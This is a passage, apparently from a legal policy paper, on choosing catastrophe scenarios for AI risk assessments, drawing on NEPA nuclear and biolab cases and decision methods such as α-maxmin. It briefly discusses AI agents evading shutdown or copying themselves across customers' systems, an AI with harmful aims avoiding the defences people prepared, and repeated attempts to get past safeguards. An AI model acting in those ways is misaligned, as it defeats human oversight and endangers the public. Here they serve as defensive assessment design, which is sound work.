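That is good advice for an official making a decision, but it is less helpful for choosing scenarios. Suppose a company expects to gain $10 billion from releasing a model that could cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the company counts the whole loss and goes ahead, it must think the chance of disaster is below 1 in 100, but we can't tell from its choice whether it believes 1 in 200 or 1 in a billion. The reasoning is also circular, because the probability would come from the decision that the assessment is supposed to inform.

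Phillips-Robins also gives an example of how wrong a confident estimate can be. Between 1871 and 2021, the S&P 500 index of American shares rose by as much as 50.3 percent in a month and fell by as much as 26.4 percent. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the records would have been a rise of about 16 percent and a fall of about 15 percent. Share prices have "fat tails", meaning that extreme changes are much more common than the bell curve predicts. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, explains that because few extreme events appear in the data, analysts cannot tell in advance how fat the tail is. Analysts with only a few years of AI incident reports would have the same problem.

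Phillips-Robins does not trust the numbers alone either. His draft amendment to Circular A-4 would require agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of acting on catastrophic risks and to explain in words why an action makes sense, especially if the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He reasons that a claim to save ten lives may be plausible, while a claim to save billions suggests a mistake in the evaluation. Under separate principles, agencies would keep a register of relevant catastrophic risks and would not ignore one merely because it falls below an arbitrary cut-off. Someone who believes in deep uncertainty could accept all of these proposals except the requirement to quantify.

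### Weighing the best case against the worst

The technique that Farber finds most attractive is called α-maxmin. The user takes the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, and gives the worst a weight, α, between 0 and 1. The best outcome gets the rest of the weight:

weighted harm = α × worst-case harm + (1 − α) × best-case harm

If the weight α is 1, only the worst case counts. The weight measures how pessimistic the user wants to be, so it is not a probability.

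In Farber's example, two models of the same decision give expected harms of $1 billion and $10 billion, and nobody knows how likely either model is to be right. Farber does not choose how much weight to give each model. If the $10 billion estimate gets a weight of 0.7, the weighted harm is 0.7 × $10 billion + 0.3 × $1 billion, or $7.3 billion. If it gets a weight of 0.3, the weighted harm is $3.7 billion.

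An official can use the same arithmetic to compare options. Suppose the full release of an AI agent would produce a gain of $60 billion at best and a loss of $100 billion at worst. A limited release would produce a gain of $20 billion at best and a loss of $20 billion at worst, and withholding the agent would produce no gain or loss.

| Weight on the worst case | Full release | Limited release | No release |
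|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $28 billion gain | $12 billion gain | 0 |
| 0.4 | $4 billion loss | $4 billion gain | 0 |
| 0.6 | $36 billion loss | $4 billion loss | 0 |

Full release is the best option for any weight below one-third, and limited release is best between one-third and one-half. Above one-half, the company should not release the agent. An assessor could report these switching points without choosing a weight, and readers would see how pessimistic they must be to prefer limited release or no release.

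The calculation does not determine which worst case to use. If a third model with an expected harm of $1,000 billion is added to Farber's example, the weighted harm at the optimistic weight of 0.3 rises from $3.7 billion to $300.7 billion. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.7 in the original example only about doubled the weighted harm. The most important decision is therefore whether the third model is plausible enough to count, and somebody has to make it before the calculation starts.

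Farber's climate example is sensitive in the same way. Farber supposed that warming would bring a $1 trillion benefit at best and the complete collapse of the world economy at worst, and put a weight of only 0.01 on the collapse. He valued the collapse at $1,000 trillion and got a weighted loss of about $9 trillion, enough to justify serious spending on prevention even for an optimist. But the estimate he cited was 10^16 dollars, or $10,000 trillion, which gives a weighted loss of about $99 trillion. His conclusion holds with either figure, but accidentally dropping a zero from the worst case made the weighted loss about eleven times too small.

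Farber suggests cutting off a fat tail at some plausible worst case and giving that case a heavy weight to make up for the worse outcomes left out. He does not say where to cut. He also suggests that OMB could set standard values of α so that agencies do not each choose their own. For AI assessments, a standard worst case would probably help more than a standard weight.

The method also leaves out everything between the extremes, so an assessor could study twenty moderate disasters without changing the result. Farber mentions a variant that adds the average outcome of the better-understood middle range, but it requires probabilities that may be missing. An assessor should therefore choose the scenarios some other way, then use α-maxmin to compare options.

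### Sunstein for and against worst cases

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued both for and against giving the worst case special treatment. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defended precautions against worst cases partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a truly catastrophic loss matters, even at a low probability. Politicians also tend to delay when they must pay for a precaution now and the benefit will come much later. Sunstein offered several versions of the principle, which Farber lists from mildest to strictest:

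- Regulators take even highly unlikely catastrophes into account.
- They pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance, and decide how large it should be partly by its cost.
- They identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

Only the mildest version can serve directly as a rule about what to study, because the stricter ones concern what a regulator does with the results. A legislature could therefore require companies to study unlikely catastrophes without promising to do whatever it takes to prevent them.

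Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that when regulators do not know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. An AI company keeps such an option when it releases a model only through its own servers, because it can still withdraw the model. If the company plans to give up that option, the assessment should include a scenario in which it later regrets doing so, since assessors can tell that the choice is irreversible without knowing a probability.

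Sunstein's case against worst-case thinking relies on "probability neglect", the tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and forget how unlikely it is. According to Farber, Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle often seems to offer guidance only because of this tendency. A worst-case analysis can also lead readers to neglect probability, particularly if it gives no indication of likelihood. Defenders of precaution reply that a duty to consider bad outcomes makes people produce information that they would not otherwise look for. Together, these arguments give assessors good reason to investigate a worst case but present it carefully. An assessor who cannot give a probability can still identify the scenario's least supported step in the first sentence.

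Sunstein has also generally opposed using maximin for public policy. Under this rule, an official chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. An official who followed maximin would reject the drug. The rule also can't rank the options if every one leaves some chance of the same disaster, as every pandemic policy does.

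Sunstein does accept maximin for some catastrophic risks that have no known probability, and Kolt, another legal scholar, applies that exception to AI in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024). A "black swan" is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt proposes that regulators should:

- try to anticipate large-scale harm
- use several kinds of safeguard that are unlikely to fail together
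- choose methods that still work as AI systems multiply
- keep testing new approaches
- give worst outcomes more weight when comparing costs and benefits.

Kolt does not say how much more weight to give the worst outcome, or how to identify it. The advice about safeguards that fail separately is more useful for choosing scenarios, because an assessor can look for a single event that would defeat every safeguard.

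### Testing a plan against many futures

Analysts can also start from a proposed policy instead of a disaster. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making, which Farber compares to a stress test. Analysts use a computer model to test the policy under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, including favourable ones. They then use statistics to find the conditions under which the policy fails, revise the policy and run the model again. The aim is a policy that works tolerably well in many futures, even if another would do better in the future that seems most likely.

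The conditions under which a plan fails can serve as scenarios. For an AI agent, analysts might vary the number of copies in use, the share of copies with the same fault, and the time staff take to notice a problem. If the shutdown plan fails whenever more than half the copies share a fault and staff take longer than two hours to notice, that combination belongs in the assessment even though nobody has estimated its probability. This makes it harder for a company to consider only the disasters its plan can handle.

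The method needs a model that behaves like the real system. Engineers can check a model of flooding against past floods, but there is no comparable record of agents evading shutdown. The company also chooses the assumptions. If it assumes staff never take longer than 30 minutes, no run will show the two-hour failure. Readers may also mistake the share of failed runs for a probability, but a 5 percent failure rate means only that the plan failed in 5 percent of the combinations the analysts chose.

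Where no adequate model exists, people have to write the scenarios themselves. Farber found no single right way to do this, but he lists good practices such as collecting people's judgments separately before combining them, extending current trends, and looking at the same data under different assumptions. He also recommends using standard scenarios where possible. In climate research, for example, many teams use the same descriptions of how society might develop, so they can compare their results.

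Climate scientists also describe some futures that they consider extremely unlikely but cannot rule out. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, includes "storylines" of very high warming. It also reports deep uncertainty about the possible collapse of West Antarctic ice sheets above 3°C of warming. An AI regulator could publish similar scenarios for all companies to use, so that none could choose conditions that suited its own models. However, every company might then prepare for the same few scenarios and overlook the rest.

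### Harms that nobody has imagined

Standard scenarios do not help with a disaster that nobody has described. Phillips-Robins's argument about bets does not help either, since people cannot bet on an event they have never thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, consider this the central problem in analysing the risks of frontier AI. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. To shrink the unimagined group, they propose a cycle:

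1. An organisation writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including the decisions that lead to it.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a stated period and how much damage it would do.
3. The organisation combines these estimates with evidence from real events and publishes the results with the story.
4. It writes a new story, and the cycle repeats.

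The U.S. Treasury already does part of this for terrorism insurance by asking insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks described in detail.

The writers and the underwriters should be separate groups, because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to find it convincing. Underwriters who had no part in writing it can more easily decide that the event is almost impossible, so the cycle can reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency.

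Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst misses by not speculating. Suppose a kind of disaster happens λ times a year on average, with an average loss of ξ, and the analyst has a probability π of noticing the risk anyway. The analyst will underestimate the expected yearly loss by an average of (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If a disaster is expected once in 1,000 years with a loss of $100 billion, an analyst with a 20 percent chance of noticing the risk would leave out $80 million a year on average.

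That benefit depends on the underwriters being roughly right, and nobody can check their estimates against a disaster that has not happened. The calculation allows for random errors in the estimated losses, which would tend to cancel out over many stories, but a bias shared by the underwriters would remain. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious underwriters could push an estimate high enough for a regulator to ban something that is not very dangerous.

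The cost of a disaster is easier to estimate from a detailed story, but detailed stories carry the same danger as splitting one scenario into ten. Underwriters should therefore also estimate the probability of the general kind of disaster each story represents.

Writers also tend to imagine disasters that resemble familiar ones or make dramatic reading, so Carpenter and colleagues recommend varied teams. They also raise the possibility that an AI system with harmful aims might avoid the actions people have prepared for and choose something they have not imagined, so some scenarios may have to stay secret. But fewer people could then check those scenarios or learn from them.

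A cycle like this also needs a stopping point. In theory, the organisation should stop when another scenario would not be worth the effort of writing it, but that depends on what the writers would find. A drafter could set a simpler test that lets the assessor stop once two different teams in a row have found nothing that would change a safeguard or the decision.

Kolt suggests an experiment that could show whether such searches work. Regulators would pay people who find weaknesses in high-risk AI systems, then plant a few weaknesses and see whether anyone reports them. A regulator could test a company's scenario writers similarly, by withholding a well-documented failure the company has not heard about and checking whether the writers think of it. If they miss it, they have probably missed other failures too.

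### Procedures for choosing scenarios

A drafter can turn these ideas into duties that govern how the assessor chooses scenarios, with no need for a probability.

The rule could list a minimum set of scenario families, each grouping disasters with the same kind of cause and harm, and require at least one scenario from each. For example, the loss-of-control family would include an agent that evades shutdown across several customers. But an assessor could comply by choosing the mildest scenario in each family, much as the Corps modelled an average oil spill at Galveston. To prevent this, the rule could require at least one scenario per family to assume that the main safeguard has already failed. The assessor would then have to describe what happens next instead of explaining why the safeguard will work.

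A list of families does not help much with new kinds of harm, so the assessor should also ask several people or teams, at least one from outside the company, to write down scenarios before seeing anyone else's. Comparing their lists gives a rough idea of how many scenarios they have missed. Suppose one team proposes 20 scenarios, another proposes 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Ecologists who estimate fish populations by catching, marking and recatching fish would multiply 20 by 15 and divide by 10, which suggests a total of 30 scenarios. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are probably still missing.

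The estimate is reliable only if the teams think independently and every scenario is about equally easy to find. People who trained together and read the same papers will propose the same disasters, and the overlap will make the search look almost complete. Outsiders may think more freely but know too little about an unreleased model to propose anything specific. A company could also choose outsiders who are unlikely to embarrass it, which is a reason to let the regulator choose at least one team.

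Independent proposals will produce more scenarios than anyone can study, and some will be silly. The assessor should be free to leave scenarios out but should give a written reason for each omission. Phillips-Robins favours duties to give reasons because officials who must explain themselves tend to think harder and consult more widely. Acceptable reasons might be that another scenario already covers the same harm and safeguards, that the release would not make the disaster significantly more likely, or that no credible evidence supports a named step. Calling a scenario "too speculative" would not be enough, because a reviewer could not tell which step is in doubt.

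Companies will probably develop standard phrases to justify their choice of scenarios. A reviewer can detect this by checking whether the same sentence would fit a different scenario equally well. The assessor should also write down what would change each decision. For example, if the company leaves out a scenario because no agent has managed to copy itself from one customer's system to another's, it should restore the scenario as soon as an agent does so in a test. The assessment will not cover scenarios that nobody proposed, so the company should ask for new proposals after any serious incident that was not on the list.

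## Misuse, attacks and other people's decisions

Many AI catastrophes would require someone outside the company to act, such as an attacker who asks a model for help or a customer who connects it to equipment it should never control. A company may accept that such a scenario is well supported but argue that it doesn't belong in the company's assessment because someone else would cause the harm. Some AI laws partly settle this by listing kinds of misuse. For everything else, the drafter must decide how closely the harm must be connected to the company's decision. American courts have disagreed about this in terrorism cases.

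### A reasonably close link

In March 1979 an accident damaged one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania while the other was out of service for refuelling. When the owner wanted to restart the undamaged reactor, a residents' group called People Against Nuclear Energy argued that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first had to study the psychological harm to people living nearby.

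The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *Metropolitan Edison Co. v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983). It read NEPA as requiring "a reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the harm, and compared this to proximate cause, the rule in tort law that people are liable only for harm closely enough connected to what they did. The residents' distress would come from the risk of an accident rather than an accident itself, and the Court thought this made the causal chain too long, however severe the distress.

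Two of the footnotes matter more for catastrophes than the ruling does. In one, the Supreme Court warned that a harm too remote for damages in a tort case may still belong in an EIS, because the two bodies of law have different purposes. In the other, it said that harm from an actual accident is "an entirely different case" from the fear of one. The NRC had already studied such accidents at Three Mile Island.

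The decision therefore doesn't allow agencies to leave out accidents in general. But the justices did not consider deliberate disasters, and after the September 2001 attacks two appeals courts disagreed about whether the same test applied to them.

### Two answers on terrorism

In December 2001 a power company applied to store used fuel at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, in up to 140 steel and concrete casks. San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and other groups wanted the environmental review to cover a terrorist attack. The NRC refused, relying on four reasons it had given in the dispute over the Utah storage casks:

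- An attack was too far removed from the natural consequences of granting a licence.
- Nobody could determine how likely it was, so the analysis would be meaningless.
- NEPA no longer required a worst-case analysis.
- A public process was the wrong place for sensitive security matters.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit rejected all four of the Commission's reasons for leaving terrorist attacks out of its environmental review. Judge Thomas, writing for the court, divided the causal chain into a government action, a change in the physical environment and an effect on people. The Three Mile Island decision concerned the link between the change and the effect. The Diablo Canyon dispute was about the earlier link, whether the licence could lead to an attack, so he asked only whether an attack was "remote and highly speculative".

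The Ninth Circuit had used this test in 1988 to excuse the Air Force from studying nuclear war when it built an emergency communications network. At Diablo Canyon, however, the groups claimed that the casks would make an attack on the site more likely, and the NRC had not answered that claim. Judge Thomas also found the NRC's position hard to reconcile with its conduct. The NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security against terrorists, and since 1977 it had required nuclear plants to prepare for a defined kind of attack.

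The Third Circuit reached the opposite result when New Jersey asked the NRC to study an aircraft attack before renewing the Oyster Creek nuclear plant's licence for 20 years. In *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009), Judge Roth applied the Three Mile Island test and a 2004 Supreme Court decision. The Supreme Court had held that a safety agency did not have to study pollution from Mexican trucks that it had no power to keep out of the country. Roth concluded that an agency's responsibility extends roughly as far as its control. The NRC controls the equipment inside a plant but not the airspace above it. An attack would require a crime and a failure by every agency responsible for preventing it.

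Roth found support in tort law, where another person's crime often relieves a defendant of liability. The Third Circuit had earlier held that fertiliser manufacturers were not liable for the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, although the bombers had used their products.

The fertiliser comparison is the weakest part of the opinion. A tort court decides who should pay, so it can sensibly ask whether the terrorist was more to blame than the manufacturer. But an impact assessment is meant to inform a decision, and the terrorist's guilt does not reduce the number of people who would die. The Supreme Court had warned in a footnote against treating the two questions as identical. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) also found the causation ruling troubling because the court had not considered NEPA's purposes.

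The argument about control is better, but an agency that cannot stop an attacker may still be able to limit the damage. In comments on Diablo Canyon, California's energy commission had asked about spacing the casks and protecting them with earth banks. The NRC could change both without controlling aircraft. It could also refuse the licence, whereas the agency in the truck case had to certify every truck that met its rules.

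New Jersey might still have deserved to lose. As Roth pointed out, renewing an old plant's licence arguably has a weaker connection to an attack than building a new storage site. The NRC had also concluded in an earlier study of all plants that sabotage would do no more damage than a severe internal accident. New Jersey offered no evidence against this, so the court could have decided the case on that ground without ruling on causation.

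The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement, though *Seven County* gave agencies more freedom to leave out the effects of separate projects. A drafter can avoid the disagreement by including harm from another person's act if the assessed activity makes that act significantly easier, more likely or more damaging, and the assessor could reduce the harm, if necessary by not going ahead with the activity. This test would exclude the nuclear war in the Air Force case unless there was evidence that the network made war more likely.

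### Attacks without a probability

The NRC said that no state-of-the-art method could establish the likelihood of an attack on a particular plant. Judge Thomas replied that an agency can study how attackers might strike, what weapons they might use, where the plant is weak and what would escape without putting a number on that likelihood. In 1983 the NRC itself had recommended using expert judgment and hypothetical scenarios to study accidents with little data, including those caused by sabotage. The groups had asked only for an analysis of the range of damage an attack might do, not of the worst possible attack.

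The Third Circuit agreed that an agency cannot avoid NEPA just by calling a risk unquantifiable, but it required the challenger to show that a more meaningful analysis was possible. That burden is fair when the challenger can study the plant's design, but much less fair when the risk comes from an unreleased AI model that outsiders cannot test.

Assessors usually can't estimate the chance that somebody will try to misuse a model. They can often say more about the chance that an attempt would succeed and the damage if it did. Suppose tests show that a model's safeguards stop 98 percent of attempts to get forbidden help. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 different approaches has about an 87 percent chance of getting through at least once. The company can report this without estimating how many people would try that many times.

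Agencies have found the duty to study attacks fairly easy to meet. After the Diablo Canyon ruling, the NRC considered site features that reduced the risk, estimated the greatest credible damage and again found no significant impact. The Ninth Circuit let the new review stand in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (2011). In *San Diego Navy Broadway Complex Coalition v. U.S. Department of Defense*, the court held that the Navy had to consider an attack on a site in downtown San Diego, but found that the Navy had done enough.

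### Theft and sabotage at Livermore

The Energy Department had a similar dispute over a small biological laboratory at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. Staff at the biological laboratory would work with germs that can cause serious or fatal disease and may spread through the air. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit sent the environmental assessment back because it had ignored terrorism. The department revised it in 2008, and the biological laboratory opened in February 2009, according to Wampler's *Federal appeals court upholds LLNL center*.

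Because attacks can take endless forms, the Department of Energy grouped them into three kinds. The Ninth Circuit accepted its treatment of each kind in *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012).

The department reused an Army accident model to assess a direct attack, such as a bomb or a deliberate plane crash. In the model, a litre of bacteria leaks from six badly sealed centrifuge tubes and puts almost 10 billion germs into the air. The department treated this release as the upper limit for an attack as well. It added that the laboratory would hold little material and that a fire would probably kill many of the germs.

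Using an accident to set an upper limit on the harm from an attack saves work, but the accident must be at least as bad as the attack. The Army's model assumed that one air filter still removed 95 percent of the germs. If a bomb opened a wall and the air bypassed the filter, up to 20 times as much could escape from the same spill. A reviewer should check whether the accident model relies on a safeguard that an attacker could destroy. The opponents tried to introduce a National Research Council report that criticised using centrifuge models for terrorism, but the trial judge refused to admit it, partly because they had not followed the local court rules.

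To assess the risk of theft by an outsider, the department compared Livermore with more than 1,350 similar laboratories in the United States. Many had the same germs and weaker security, and some of the germs also occur in nature. The department argued that one more well-guarded laboratory would hardly change a thief's opportunities. This is reasonable for a single laboratory, but if every laboratory used the same argument, nobody would assess their combined risk.

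To assess the risk of theft by an employee, the department estimated how likely a staff member was to have a motive and then considered what a thief could do. Fewer than ten people, all screened, would have access. The germs were in frozen two-millilitre vials, so a thief would have to grow more before an attack. The department gave no measured probability, and Judge Smith required only a "convincing statement" of why the threat did not need a full EIS.

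The court gave the department a lot of deference. In 2008, inspectors staged a mock attack on the part of the Livermore site that held nuclear material and gave the guards the lowest possible rating. The department had cited the site's strong security as a reason not to worry about theft, yet it decided that the failed test did not significantly change its conclusions about the biological laboratory, and the court accepted that decision. Under an AI rule, a failed test like this should trigger a reassessment of the scenario.

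### The Boston laboratory

Boston University planned a laboratory in a crowded part of Boston for research on germs such as the Ebola virus. For the state's environmental review, the developer had to analyse a worst case. The developer assumed that somebody dropped a container of anthrax and released ten billion spores, and that all the containment systems failed. It estimated that the most exposed person outside would inhale 0.0024 of a spore, and concluded that the risk to the public was practically zero.

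But the laboratory would also handle diseases that, unlike anthrax, spread from person to person. In *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a trial judge's ruling that the state should not have approved the review. Justice Spina faulted the review for omitting the release of a contagious germ, whether by accident, theft, terrorism or another route. The review had also failed to consider other locations.

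The developer had argued that the state law covered only matters "likely to cause damage to the environment", and that a release was unlikely. Spina applied the word "likely" to the damage instead. Under his reading, the question was whether a release would probably do harm if it happened, even if the chance of a release was remote. Justice Cordy agreed with the result but warned against a broad reading, since hospitals, prisons and food factories might also spread disease. In his view, the state erred by asking for a worst case and then approving a review that did not properly provide one.

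The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which was paying for much of the construction, faced a separate federal lawsuit. In 2007, a National Research Council committee found NIH's first draft of a new risk assessment "not sound and credible". NIH then appointed a panel of 16 experts and spent another four years on the assessment. The result was more than 2,700 pages long, so NIH also published a short guide to the *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment for the Boston University National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories* (2012).

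NIH assessed the risks of 13 germs at the Boston site and at two alternatives, one suburban and one rural. It began with more than 300 possible incidents, sorted them into 34 types and chose five scenarios to represent them. The table gives the estimates Judge Saris summarised when she ruled for NIH in *Allen v. National Institutes of Health* (2013).

| Scenario | Estimated frequency | Exposure |
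|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge tube breaks | Once in 1 to 100 years | Moderate for laboratory workers, none for the public |
| Needle pricks a worker | Once in 1 to 100 years; once in 100 to 10,000 years if nobody detects or reports it | Low for the worker, none for the public at first |
| Earthquake destroys the building | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years | High for workers, moderate for the public |
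| Aircraft hits the building | Once in 10,000 to 1 million years | High for workers, moderate for the public |
| Deliberate attack | No estimate | High for workers, moderate for the public |

An infected laboratory worker was more likely to spread disease to the public than the most dramatic scenario, an earthquake that destroyed the building. For the earthquake, the highest estimate was one public infection in 100,000 years, from Rift Valley fever. A worker who caught the 1918 influenza virus without knowing it could take it home, and NIH estimated that the virus would spread to the public this way once in 550 to 16,000 years. Over the laboratory's planned life of 50 years, that is a chance of between 0.3 and 9 percent. NIH correctly concluded that no such infection was likely, but a reader might still want to know how high the chance could be.

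NIH called the frequency of deliberate attacks unknowable. A confidential threat assessment described 11 scenarios, from an employee who secretly removes a germ to extremists who bomb the building, and ranked insiders as the greatest threat. NIH concluded that none of the scenarios could do more harm than the earthquake, because the earthquake would release everything in the building at once.

That limit is sensible for a bomb, but not for a thief who releases a stolen germ elsewhere. NIH mentioned a terrorist who sprays a stolen germ into a crowd, then declined to estimate the harm because the terrorist could choose any location. It could have used a few standard locations, such as a railway station, just as it used one severe earthquake to represent many possible ones. The same omission would be serious in an AI assessment, because most harm from misuse would happen far from the company's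 premises.

### A model that could help an attacker

Suppose tests show that a model gives people with basic laboratory training real help in making a dangerous virus. The company keeps the model on its own servers and sells access to it.

Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the company would have to analyse this misuse unless it was remote and highly speculative, which would be difficult to argue if the company employed a team to block such requests. The company might object that the rule punishes it for being careful. In an earlier case about a possible missile accident at a Navy base, the Ninth Circuit held that taking precautions does not by itself create a duty to write a NEPA review. An AI rule could likewise treat precautions as evidence that a risk is real without making them an automatic trigger for review.

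The Third Circuit's approach should lead to the same result here, because the company controls much more than the NRC did at Oyster Creek. It can refuse the request, watch for suspicious accounts or withdraw the model. Its best argument would be that it resembles the fertiliser manufacturers, who sold a useful product that criminals abused. But even tort law makes an exception if someone should have realised that they were creating an opportunity for crime and that somebody might take it, for example because "a recognizable percentage of humanity" is likely to yield to the temptation. Would-be mass murderers are a tiny percentage of humanity, but if one in a million of a model's 100 million users wants to use it for an attack, that is 100 people.

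The company should then measure how much the model adds. It could give similar volunteers a harmless task that needs the same skills, let half use the model and the rest use only ordinary sources, and compare the results. If both groups do equally well, the model probably adds little for people like them, though it might still help experts or teams with more time.

The choice of comparison can decide the outcome, as it did at Livermore. If "ordinary sources" include rival models, each company can say that its own model adds almost nothing, even if all the models together have made an attack much easier. The company should therefore report two comparisons, one with everything already available and one without any AI models. The first is more useful for deciding whether to release the model, and regulators need the second to see the risk from the whole industry.

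The assessment should treat theft as a separate scenario, and the Livermore categories of outsider and insider are a good start. However, the department's reassurances don't apply well to AI models. Livermore checked its stocks regularly, so somebody would notice a missing vial, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. A stolen germ also has to be grown, whereas a thief can use a copied model as soon as they have suitable computers. The assessment should include the number of people who can access the weights and assume that a thief will remove the safeguards.

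### Downloadable weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users or block their requests. Under a simple version of the Third Circuit's test, it could argue that misuse of the copies is as far beyond its control as the airspace was beyond the NRC's. Companies could then shorten their assessments by giving up control, when a safety rule should encourage them to keep it.

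The rule can prevent this if it is based on what the developer controls just before publication. At that point the developer can still publish a weaker version, remove dangerous material from the training data, give access only to selected researchers or keep the weights private. The 2004 truck decision does not help the developer either, because nothing obliges it to publish.

The analysis also has to cover lawful decisions by other people. A user may retrain the model for a different purpose and accidentally weaken its safeguards. Another company may build it into a product with access to bank accounts or industrial equipment. The developer can't list every product, but it can test the model after deliberately retraining it to ignore its safeguards, and again after connecting it to common tools. A developer that tests only the version it publishes is assuming that nobody will change the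 model, although people download weights partly to change them.

The period an assessment covers matters more for a model with published weights than for a hosted one, because someone may find a better way to use the weights two years after publication, when the developer can no longer respond. The assessment should therefore consider foreseeable improvements in tools and computing power over several years.

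Publication also lets outside researchers study the model, and people who don't trust the developer can run it themselves. These benefits belong in the decision about whether to publish and may well outweigh a small risk, but they don't justify leaving that risk out of the assessment.

### Publishing an assessment without a recipe

A detailed misuse scenario can help an attacker. The NRC gave this as a reason not to study terrorism under NEPA at all, and Roth had some sympathy, noting that security work depends on secrecy, which conflicts with NEPA's reliance on openness. In response, Judge Thomas cited a 1981 Supreme Court decision that the Navy had to consider environmental effects even if it could not publish the results. Officials still need the analysis to make their decision, and members of the public can contribute what they know even if they cannot read everything the agency writes.

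Secrecy still makes it harder for a project's opponents to challenge the evidence. When the Mothers for Peace asked to see the NRC's sensitive information in a closed hearing, the Ninth Circuit refused. In Boston, Judge Saris read the threat assessment, but the residents who were suing could neither see it nor challenge it. She did ask whether the recommended security improvements had been made, which is a useful check because secret recommendations are easy to ignore. She received sworn statements in reply, three of them under seal.

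The public part of the Boston assessment shows how much an assessor can safely disclose. NIH gave the number of attack scenarios, described the range of attackers, explained its method and published its general conclusions. None of this would help anybody break in. An AI company could divide its material in a similar way:

| Subject | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, resources and type of aim | Intelligence about particular people or groups |
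| Model's contribution | Kind of task, and how much the model improved results | Exact tasks, questions and answers |
| Safeguards | Types used, and how often they failed in tests | Methods that defeated them |
| Damage | Range of deaths and costs, with the main assumptions | Targets and conditions that would increase the damage |
| Omissions | What the company withheld, and why | The withheld text |

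If the company is unsure whether to publish a sentence, it can ask whether the sentence would help an attacker choose a target, get past a failed step or avoid a safeguard. By this test, the company can report that the model helped volunteers complete more of a laboratory procedure, but not name the step where most volunteers failed without the model, because that would show an attacker where to ask for help. Details that are harmless separately may be dangerous together, so somebody with the relevant expertise should read the whole public version before the company releases it.

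Companies may use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. A high failure rate may damage a company's reputation, but attackers can rarely use it to work out how to cause the failure, so the company should normally publish the rate. The company should give the regulator the full assessment, with a separate reason for each deletion from the public version.

Many deletions can be temporary. If testers find a way around a safeguard in a hosted model, the company can withhold the method until it has fixed the problem, then publish it so other developers can learn from it. This doesn't work once a model's weights are published, because the old copies will always have the flaw. A developer that finds a serious flaw before publication should fix it first or keep the weights private, because after releasing them it could never safely explain the flaw to the public.

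## Who reviews the choice of scenarios

A rule about which scenarios to assess has little effect if nobody checks which ones the assessor left out. Under NEPA, judges have done most of this checking, and they usually accept an agency's predictions about uncertain harm. AI laws leave this checking to regulators, employees and, in Illinois, independent auditors.

### Predictions about nuclear waste

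In the 1970s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor drew up a table of the environmental effects of making a reactor's fuel and disposing of its waste, so that licensing boards would not have to work them out for every plant. The table assumed that nothing would escape from a permanent underground waste store once it was sealed. The NRC admitted that this was uncertain but told the boards to use the assumption anyway. The D.C. Circuit ruled against the NRC because this instruction kept the uncertainty from ever affecting a licensing decision.

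The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983). It noted that the assumption had a limited purpose, since the NRC was considering the safety of waste disposal in a separate proceeding. The assumption was also only one figure in a table that deliberately overstated other releases. The Court also noted that the NRC was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

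The NRC had done a lot to earn that deference. The record included more than 1,100 pages of prepared testimony. Staff had studied how the store might fail, and estimated that a large enough meteor would hit any given square kilometre only once in 50 trillion years. The NRC had also published the main uncertainty, that water might get into the store. Nobody in the case seriously disputed that the store would probably not leak. The decision therefore supports deferring to an assessor on how much weight to give a scenario that the assessor has studied and disclosed. It is much less useful to an assessor who never mentioned the scenario.

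The point about overstated releases does not apply well to catastrophes. Overestimating routine gas releases may offset a small leak in the total, but it doesn't inform readers about a disaster. NRC Commissioner Gilinsky had argued that the agency should decide openly whether to license reactors despite the waste problem, instead of hiding a favourable answer behind a table of numbers. The waste problem was still unsolved when the D.C. Circuit struck down the NRC's rule on used fuel in 2012.

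### The Utah railway

*Seven County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil from Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) sets out the facts. The federal Surface Transportation Board accepted in its EIS that the line would lead to more drilling, and it estimated the greenhouse gases from burning the oil. It did not study the effects of drilling and refining in detail, because it had no authority over either and railways must carry whatever their customers bring. A Colorado county and several environmental groups sued, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit cancelled the Board's approval of the railway.

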